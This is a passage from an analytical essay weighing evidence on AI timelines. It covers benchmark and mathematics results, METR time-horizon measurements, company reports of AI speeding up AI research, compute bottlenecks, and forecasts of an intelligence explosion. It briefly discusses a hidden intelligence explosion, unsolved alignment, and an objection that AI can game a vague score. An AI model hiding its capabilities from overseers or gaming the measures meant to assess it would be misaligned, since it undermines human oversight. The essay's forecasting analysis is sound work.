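The same reply disputes the claim that self-driving cars show AI will change society slowly. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades it took to develop self-driving cars may show only how much practice past AI required. Future AI might learn from far fewer examples.

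In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan discussed recursive self-improvement, which could mean anything from AI testing many small changes and keeping the ones that work to AI replacing all the world's AI researchers. Even full replacement would not automatically produce superintelligence or transform the economy. A new medical treatment, for instance, often needs trials that last 10 to 15 years. Narayanan expects automated research to improve speed and efficiency, which a computer can measure, well before it produces humanlike creativity. AI's Navier–Stokes proof makes the claim about creativity harder to defend in mathematics, although a computer can check proofs too.

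Medical trials limit how soon patients benefit from AI, but not how quickly an AI company can improve its models. A government could therefore have decades to deal with changes in hospitals but very little time to deal with advances at AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if companies achieve recursive self-improvement.

Narayanan also argues that people can refuse to hand over control to AI, and that a world in which AI owns and runs companies would already be a catastrophe for democracy, even if the AI were perfectly aligned. But Hendrycks and Kulveit give reasons to think competition would make refusing difficult, and Narayanan accepts that preventing such a world will take hard political work.

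Narayanan and Kapoor have been cautious about new evidence. In May 2026 Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out in their newsletter that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had not released the code, so nobody could check how much of it the agents had copied. They still accepted that there was "mounting evidence" that agents could work alone for very long periods on certain tasks. In August Narayanan and Kapoor published early results from two case studies, titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".

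It is hard to say what evidence would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Many readers came round to it after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor called this "strange" because their theory never depended on AI progress slowing down. They said that, by the same logic, a breakthrough should not count against it. According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan once said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked well straight away in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment.

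### What both sides agree on

Narayanan and Kapoor have debated Kokotajlo and Lifland several times, once about a forecast Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical predictions proved remarkably accurate, but Kokotajlo conceded that most of its predictions about society did not. This is some evidence that AI capabilities are easier to predict than their effects on society.

At a workshop in July 2025, members of both camps looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. They published the result that November in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply.

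| What they agree on | What they still dispute |
|---|---|
| AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Whether a company could build strong AGI in the laboratory, without slow learning from real-world use |
| AI may soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much those scores reveal about real work |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Kokotajlo's median was 2030, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years |
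| Alignment is unsolved, and today's AI should not control critical systems | Whether other controls would still work on superhuman AI |
| A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Whether automated research would cause an explosion at all |

They also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That already looks too cautious for mathematics.

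If both theories predict similar events until about 2029, governments could see several years of ordinary change without learning which one was right. Kapoor and colleagues hoped to develop measures for telling the two futures apart earlier.

Both sides want AI companies to disclose their safety measures and accept independent audits. They want stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside safety researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They also want news about capabilities and safety incidents to reach the public quickly, which would make an intelligence explosion harder to hide. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete action from the US federal government even on such points of agreement.

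## Evidence on whether present methods are enough

Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team agreed that AI might soon match experts on most benchmarks, but disagreed about how well those scores measure the ability to do real work. The same uncertainty affects the dispute about whether AGI needs new methods. With gradual improvements, present methods (pretraining on text, reinforcement learning and extra computation when a model answers) will either reach AGI or stall on some kind of task.

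A stall would matter only if it affected a large share of economically valuable cognitive work. A model could be AGI without ever learning to write good poetry, but probably not without learning how its employer wants things done, because so many jobs require this.

### Exams and unpublished calculations

In January 2025, Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from specialists in many fields. The best model at the time scored 8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The specialists had tried to write questions that a quick web search could not answer, so a sceptic who thought models mostly repeat what they have read would have expected them to keep failing.

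The rise is somewhat less dramatic than it looks. Phan and colleagues discarded questions that leading models could already answer, which kept the first scores low. Fable 5.2 could also use tools. Models may have seen some test questions in training, and Sarma and colleagues point to evidence of such leaks across widely used tests. They add that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, when the best models score too high to be distinguished.

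*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) consists of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, so leaks cannot explain its results. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. Sceptics had good reason to expect a lower score, because one error can ruin a long calculation. If a calculation has 100 steps and each has a 1% chance of an uncorrected error, only 37% of the answers will be right. To get 98% of such calculations right, a model can make an uncorrected error in only about one step in 5,000. GPT-6 Astra therefore either makes very few mistakes or catches most of them. But a physicist had already chosen each problem and stated it precisely, which is often a large part of research.

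### Open problems in mathematics

AI models solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. There was still good reason to doubt that they could do research because, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out, Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt still put AI at "about the level of a contest problem", a judgement that was obsolete by May, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Jeremy Avigad (2026) recalls also telling audiences in January that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics.

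That changed within months. In July, AI resolved a problem open since 1939, and mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning (Fortune, 2026). In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Of the 95 problems in the top 300 resolved in 2026, people working without AI resolved only seven, according to the same analysis, quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026).

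Those counts leave out the problems on which AI failed, a kind of selection bias that the mathematician Terence Tao discussed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. For OpenAI's release of 6 October, the number of attempts is known. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372. OpenAI counted 63% of these results, or about 234, as full solutions, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of the problems it tried. Mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, so the 6% should not be judged like an exam score. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, worth perhaps $100 to $1,000, so the model did not need an enormous search for each one.

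Only 21% of the 372 results were counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim, even though a computer can search for these quickly by trying many candidates. djbinder found a similar share among AI's results on the top 300 problems, slightly below the share in human work over the past decade.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a harder test of originality. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem in which the task is to find true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. Better algorithms had reduced this to roughly 1.3^n, but that is still exponential, since each extra variable multiplies the work by a fixed factor. According to the hypothesis, no algorithm could avoid this kind of growth.

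In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), after an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm. The exponent in 2^o(n) grows more slowly than n, which the hypothesis had ruled out for 3-SAT. Researchers had assumed the hypothesis in many other results, so a system that only imitated expert writing would have been unlikely to look for such an algorithm.

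AI also used known ideas in surprising places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The technique replaces one kind of geometric space with another. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". The technique came from human papers, but mathematicians also make much of their progress by moving ideas between fields.

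AGI also has to do economically valuable work, and the October results provide little direct evidence of that. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no immediate practical use for any of them. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a standard tool in signal processing, but the theoretical speedup is far too small to be useful in practice. He expects the underlying ideas to become useful once people understand them.

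### Ord's reply to the mathematics results

In August 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that proof is only one part of mathematics, as calculation was before computers took it over. Mathematicians also choose which questions to ask and occasionally start new fields. Ord saw very little evidence that AI could do either.

Choosing mathematical questions is hard because there are so many. There are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would never reach the interesting ones by going through them in order. A program that recognised interesting questions would also have too many to check, so mathematicians must somehow find good questions without considering most of the bad ones.

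Ord also measures how much of a discovery is already in the question. If a theorem takes 300 bits of information to state, the matching yes-or-no question contains 299 of them, and the answer adds one. Ord concludes that finding the question can be half the work or more. But the number of bits doesn't measure how hard the question is to answer. The Riemann hypothesis fits on one line, and mathematicians spent more than 160 years trying to find out whether it was true.

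The argument about training is stronger. Developers can reward a model for a correct proof because a computer can check it, but nobody has a comparable way to score how good a question is. In an interview with Patel, Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discussed how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. Ord's example of curved geometry fits this, since mathematicians developed it in the 19th century and physicists later used it to describe space and time.

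Ord accepts that AI might learn to do these things, perhaps very quickly. Hardly anyone has ever founded a field of mathematics, so an AI that couldn't do so would still count as AGI. But managers, doctors and engineers all have to decide which problem to work on, and an AI that never learned to do this would fall well short of AGI.

### Ordinary work and learning on the job

A change to a program can pass every automatic test and still be unacceptable, for example because it duplicates existing code or makes later work harder. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes by whether the project's maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

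This result is much weaker than the physics result, although the two scores are not directly comparable. Benchmark designers choose difficult tasks, so 49.1% does not mean that maintainers would reject half of all AI-written code. The benchmark was only weeks old, and scores on earlier ones rose quickly. If scores on this one rise as fast, it will be harder to argue that present methods stall when quality depends on human judgement.

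The lack of lasting learning is a more serious limitation. Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion published in late November, that models are still worse than people at almost everything, partly because they lack basic learning abilities. He said a model can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot replace his video editor.

Suppose an editor spends six months on a show and learns which pauses to cut. A model can save notes such as "cut pauses longer than two seconds" and read them before the next episode. But the editor also knows which long pauses are funny, and may not be able to explain why. Longer memory will help only if such notes or examples can capture the useful part of experience. Otherwise the model itself will have to change as it works, and continual learning of that kind is not yet solved.

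### The supply of data

Developers may also run out of good human-written text. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of text, so if developers increase both equally, four times the compute requires twice the text. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the need for text would double annually and grow 32-fold in five years, much faster than people write new text.

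Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The datasets had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and producing synthetic data, or computer-generated training material.

Genewein and colleagues think models could get past the shortage of data fairly smoothly by learning from their own attempts at tasks, in simulations or the real world. This works well in mathematics, where a computer can discard the failed proofs. AI can also make more human mathematics checkable. Anthropic reports that its new models translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can verify in 30 hours. But in much ordinary work, the data shortage comes from a lack of reliable feedback. A model that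 generates a million business strategies, for example, has no quick way to find the good ones.

### Why both sides can claim the results

Recent progress owes much to reinforcement learning and computation at answer time, not only to larger pretraining runs. People who think present methods are enough can accurately say that developers kept the same basic kind of network and taught it to reason for longer. Sceptics can answer, just as accurately, that they only ever doubted scaling and that companies had to add something else.

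The sceptics also have more specific reasons to say the results fit their views. LeCun had already made an exception for mathematics and coding. Marcus can point to the programs that check proofs, since they follow explicit rules. But only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete computer-checked proof, so the models evidently did not rely on such programs for every result.

Whether reinforcement learning counts as a new method makes little difference to governments, because companies added it to existing models within a few years. The sceptics could be right that something was missing, but governments would still have little extra time if companies added continual learning in the same way.

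### Patel's change of mind

In early 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He had argued for about a year and a half that models' inability to learn as people do made them less productive than their test scores suggested. He had also asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why models that knew a great deal about many fields did not connect ideas and make discoveries.

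Recent progress in mathematics is evidence that present methods are enough. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, traces that progress from models that could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 to one that solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

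He answers Ord that AI solved that problem without needing to ask profound questions. AI research may need such questions even less than mathematics does, because companies mainly want recipes that train better models, and they can measure whether a recipe works. Improvements found on one task can also help with others. For example, researchers designed the transformer to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating text and images.

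Patel continues to think that present models lack important abilities, but he now thinks AI that is still bad at most jobs could find the methods needed to supply them. His new forecast is therefore weak evidence that present methods will reach AGI by themselves, because it depends on whether AI can automate research before it learns to do everything else.

Cindy Wu objected in a response to the essay that someone first has to turn a vague goal into a score that AI cannot game, and that this is most of the work of making AGI. Patel suggested several possible scores, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how many open mathematical problems it solves. Both are easy to measure, but a model could do well on them and still be unable to learn a video editor's job.

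Other forecasters have seen the same results and still expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

### Observations that would settle the matter

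Researchers could test present methods by putting a model in an ordinary job for six months and then comparing it with a fresh copy that had the same notes. This would be more useful than another high exam score, which would add little to the evidence. If the experienced model did much better, it would have learned something the notes did not contain. If it also improved as fast as a new employee, the main objection to present methods would no longer hold.

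Video games offer a quicker test. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games store, by 2027, but his median date for full automation is still 2040, so winning alone would not settle his disagreement with Kokotajlo. How much practice the AI needs matters more. An AI that needed a million attempts would have the weakness that sceptics describe, while one that mastered an unfamiliar game in as many hours as a person would be good evidence against them.

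Mathematicians could test Ord's claim by ranking questions from AI and from people without knowing which were which, then checking a few years later which had led to new work. For practical work, Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider forecasts that AGI is far off if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research.

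If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, developers would have a thousand times as much after three years. If models could then prove even harder theorems but still could not learn a job, select good questions or satisfy a software maintainer, the sceptics' case would be much stronger, and more effective compute would probably not be enough to reach AGI. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that present methods will reach their limits by the end of the decade, and equally possible that progress will continue until then without a major obstacle.

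## Evidence on whether automated research would speed up AI progress sharply

Patel's new forecast assumes that AI will find the methods today's models lack. For that to happen soon, AI has to be good at AI research, and the extra research has to speed up progress a great deal. The evidence that AI can do research is strong for tasks with a measurable goal and weak for other tasks. A few companies hold most of the evidence about how much that research speeds up progress.

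### METR's time horizons

METR measures models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Another year at that rate would bring the horizon to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

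To calculate a horizon, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 27 hours and a β of 1, a model would complete 80% of tasks that take a person just under 7 hours, and 21% of tasks that take 100 hours. So a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for 27 hours, or that a company can safely give it any job of that length.

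METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain, because it had few attempts at some tasks and nobody completed others, so it had to guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if METR's testers were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be as short as 12 or as long as 62. METR may also have used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If so, it has underestimated how long those tasks take, and horizons are growing faster than it estimates.

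Each doubling of the time horizon also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The time horizon of Anthropic's models rose from about 4 minutes to an hour and a half between March 2024 and early 2025, so that year's rise overstates their progress. The more recent doublings don't have this problem, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with length for longer tasks.

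A more serious limitation is that most of the tasks have answers a computer can check. METR also tried some tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Similarly, the research group Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures of AI capability and found it on three, mainly in programming and mathematics. It warned that other abilities may not have sped up.

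METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment on how much a better model speeds up human researchers. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. This is better evidence than asking people how much AI helps them, but it covers one task with a very clear goal. It also provides little evidence about how long it takes to decide which program to speed up.

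### What AI companies report about themselves

*When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. It also says that people supply the goal of engineering work but no longer need to supply the method, and that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also says that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. That figure depends on how one counts decisions. If people make 3 decisions out of 100, those 3 could still determine whether the project succeeds.

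OpenAI published its own account in September 2026. Its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher spent over $600 a day on running agents. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as three days of research output, but OpenAI measured effort, and agents can spend days on ideas that don't work. A person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. Researchers delegated very little high-level planning to agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures (*Research acceleration*, 2026).

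Newer figures from November are just as uneven. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, with fairly vague instructions. Yet OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

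Critics have several reasons to distrust such figures. Eight times as much code may not mean eight times as many features, since programs could be longer and more experiments discarded. Staff can also misjudge their own speedup in surveys. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The models have improved enormously since then, but people may still be bad at judging the effect. The 4x speedup in Anthropic's April survey is therefore weaker evidence than METR's 1.8x, although the two measure different things.

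Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that company data contradict the trend in time horizons. If that trend continued to September 2026, AI would complete 26.7-hour tasks with an 80% success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure for actual work at OpenAI and 177 times the figure for Google, which implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

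That gap is partly misleading, because real work includes tasks that are impossible or badly described. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no model could reach 80% at any length. The slow growth in OpenAI's figure from June to October is more useful evidence, since the share of impossible tasks probably changed less than the models did. But researchers may have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some progress.

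### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much better access to Anthropic's data than other outsiders have had. From August to October 2026, its staff held about fifteen interviews there and examined internal records of test scores, compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

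The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The calculation also assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at every level.

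METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Taking 80% of the excess over the old rate gives:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

This is close to the 1.7x that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derive for the AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. With the all-developer figure of 1.4, the same calculation gives only 1.32x. Readers can't easily judge which estimate is more accurate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers.

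Companies have reasons to report low figures as well as high ones. Fast progress attracts investors, but it can also bring a company closer to its own safety thresholds. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

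The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met if overall progress doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR is more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

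Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. This is important evidence against the view that automation would have no effect. But a bottleneck that limits progress to three times the old rate might not be visible at twice the old rate.

### A test of open-ended research

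In a test outside the companies, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents whole research projects on two questions that people had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, and the researchers who had worked on those questions judged the resulting papers and rejected both. A second model with different supporting software failed in similar ways. The test is part of CRUX, a Princeton project whose members recorded their predictions before the agents started, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026).

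Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may judge a machine's answer to their own question harshly. Still, the failures fit METR's results on judgement tasks and OpenAI's report that people do most of the planning. They are harder to reconcile with the claim that AI is about to replace researchers entirely.

The results don't contradict METR's finding at Anthropic, though. A company with good human researchers can get a lot of help from agents that write code and run experiments, even if the agents' own ideas are poor. The test also used models from mid-2026, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of the newest models would more than double between July and December.

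### The compute bottleneck

Even if AI could do everything human researchers do, it would still have to run experiments on a limited number of chips. Suppose a company could suddenly use a hundred times as much research labour but had no more compute. The effect would depend on how well labour can substitute for compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula, with both inputs equally weighted and each starting at 1, is:

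output = (0.5 × L^r + 0.5 × C^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) / σ

L is labour and C is compute for experiments. When σ is 0.5, r is −1, and a hundredfold increase in labour gives:

1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5/1) = 1.98

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C, so the same increase gives 10 times the output. Other values give very different results:

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | Most that extra labour could ever give |
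|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.6 | About 36 | No limit |

An elasticity of 0.5 would therefore prevent an explosion unless companies also got much more compute. In 2008, Robert Chirinko reviewed studies of the elasticity between labour and ordinary capital and put it at 0.4 to 0.6.

However, AI research may not work like a factory. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from data on four AI developers between 2014 and 2024. One version of their model gave about 2.6, which means labour can replace compute quite easily. Another gave a value close to zero, which means it hardly can.

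The two versions measure research compute differently. The first uses the total amount, while the second divides that total by the size of a leading training run. Both the total and the size of leading runs grew enormously. If a company has 100 times as much compute but each full-scale experiment also needs 100 times as much, it can run no more of them than before. So the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Some improvements to AI show up in small models, but others appear only at full scale.

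The data also cover only four companies, and nearly all the labour in them was human. Automated researchers might use compute differently, for example by checking every experiment for mistakes before running it. The elasticity could also rise over time as companies reorganise their work around plentiful labour and scarce chips.

The formula helps interpret Anthropic's figures. Lifland and colleagues stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If compute for experiments stayed the same and research output determined the pace, an elasticity of 1 would require 2.9 times as much effective labour. An elasticity of 0.5 would require 5.7 times as much, and progress could then speed up only a little more before reaching the limit of twice the original pace.

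Research also drives only part of AI progress, since about half of the growth in effective compute comes from more and better hardware, according to Genewein and colleagues. If AI sped up only the other half, that half would have to run 2.4 times as fast for an overall speedup of 1.7x. That exceeds the limit of 2, so METR's estimate would count against an elasticity of 0.5. But the estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic's supply of compute for experiments may have grown during the year. With the lower speedup of 1.32x, research would have to run only 1.64 times as fast, which an elasticity of 0.5 allows.

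### Erdil's case for slower progress

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better software can keep producing much better software on a fixed supply of chips. In Patel's November debate, he called this scenario the "software-only singularity". AI would learn to use the same compute and data more efficiently, and these efficiency gains would continue for many orders of magnitude. A company might then make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of this within three years.

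He mainly questions how long the loop can last. METR's findings show that AI is already helping to improve AI, but they don't establish that the growth condition for an explosion holds, so full automation could still bring only one large jump. A year in which AI made progress 1.7 times as fast is compatible with either outcome.

Kokotajlo replied that companies are close to automating the whole research process. He thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. He expects weaknesses such as models' need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly after that. This answers people who think present models are too limited to become AGI. It is less persuasive against Erdil, because he assumes automated researchers would find those improvements without much more compute.

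Erdil has changed his mind too. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu explained why they thought AGI would take another three decades. On an Epoch AI podcast, he also argued against his colleague Matthew Barnett that AGI was a long way off, in part because he thought acting competently in the world was much harder for AI than specialised reasoning. His median for full automation is now 2040. The dates may not refer to exactly the same milestone, but one of the best-known sceptics of fast progress has brought his forecast forward by perhaps fifteen years in nineteen months.

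The two men disagree less than their dates suggest. Patel expected a debate but found that they agreed on a good deal, including that even Erdil's odds are high enough that society needs a serious plan. Someone who puts the chance of an explosion at 15% and someone who puts it at 55% could both want better measurements of it.

### How the world compares with AI 2027

The AI Futures Project found that events were unfolding at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a good result for such a detailed forecast. At that rate, events that take two years in the scenario would take about 27 to 34 months, so the most dramatic ones would come later than the scenario predicts.

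The METR report changed the group's view. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that an AI-driven speedup of 1.7x was five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be true, since the world can be behind on many of the scenario's predictions and ahead on this one. The research speedup matters more than most of the other predictions because it causes nearly everything that happens later in the scenario.

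The group now expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029. Members of the group also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

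They tried several methods, and most gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's main model, using only runs that match a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
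| Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

These methods are less independent than they look, because most draw on Anthropic's data. The METR report was the group's largest single reason for changing its forecasts. Under even the fastest of the group's earlier models, the chance of a 1.7x speedup by November was less than 4%. That model may have been badly wrong, or the 1.7x estimate may be too high. At 1.3, near the bottom of METR's range, the AI-driven speedup would be only about 1.24x, which would be much less surprising.

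The forecast in the group's first row also became slower when the forecasters added a requirement that runs match an estimated speedup of 1.2x in May. Since one extra measurement changed the forecast this much, it will probably change again.

### Measurements that would settle the question

Researchers could measure the compute bottleneck with a larger version of METR's experiment. They would give every team the same research problem and randomly assign each team a better or worse model and a larger or smaller compute budget. If the better model helped a great deal even on the small budget, labour would be a good substitute for compute. A university could run this with small models, but only AI companies could run it with models near the frontier, where experiments are most expensive and the bottleneck should be tightest.

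Companies could also test whether AI can invent new training methods. They have many unpublished methods, and could ask a model trained without knowledge of them to find something equally good. Success would be strong evidence that AI can do the creative part of research. If models kept falling far short, Kokotajlo's expectation of full automation in 2027 would be very hard to defend.

Repeating METR's work at Anthropic every few months would help most with Erdil's question. If research ran three times as fast as before with the same compute for experiments, that would rule out an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, which limits the speedup to a factor of two. If AI took over nearly all the research and progress stayed at about twice the old rate, Erdil's doubts would look justified. Interpreting either result would require records of how much compute each company used for experiments,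 since buying more chips could also speed up research.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold those records. OpenAI has published the most about its own research, and Naam wants Anthropic to publish as much. But outside evaluators also depend on the companies' permission. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. At Anthropic, METR could disclose that the company had removed evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on that evidence, but could not show the evidence to readers.

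## Evidence on whether serious harm can come before AI is widely used

The companies' control of these records matters less if AI becomes dangerous only as people use it. Problems would then appear first in a few hospitals, banks or software firms, and regulators could adapt the rules before the technology spread. But if a system can do serious harm while it is still inside the company that built it, outsiders may not see the problem until late.

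Sarma and colleagues treat progress in laboratories and diffusion into the economy as separate questions, because one can be fast while the other is slow. Some researchers worry most about fast progress with slow diffusion, since outsiders would know little about new capabilities until a company decided to release them.

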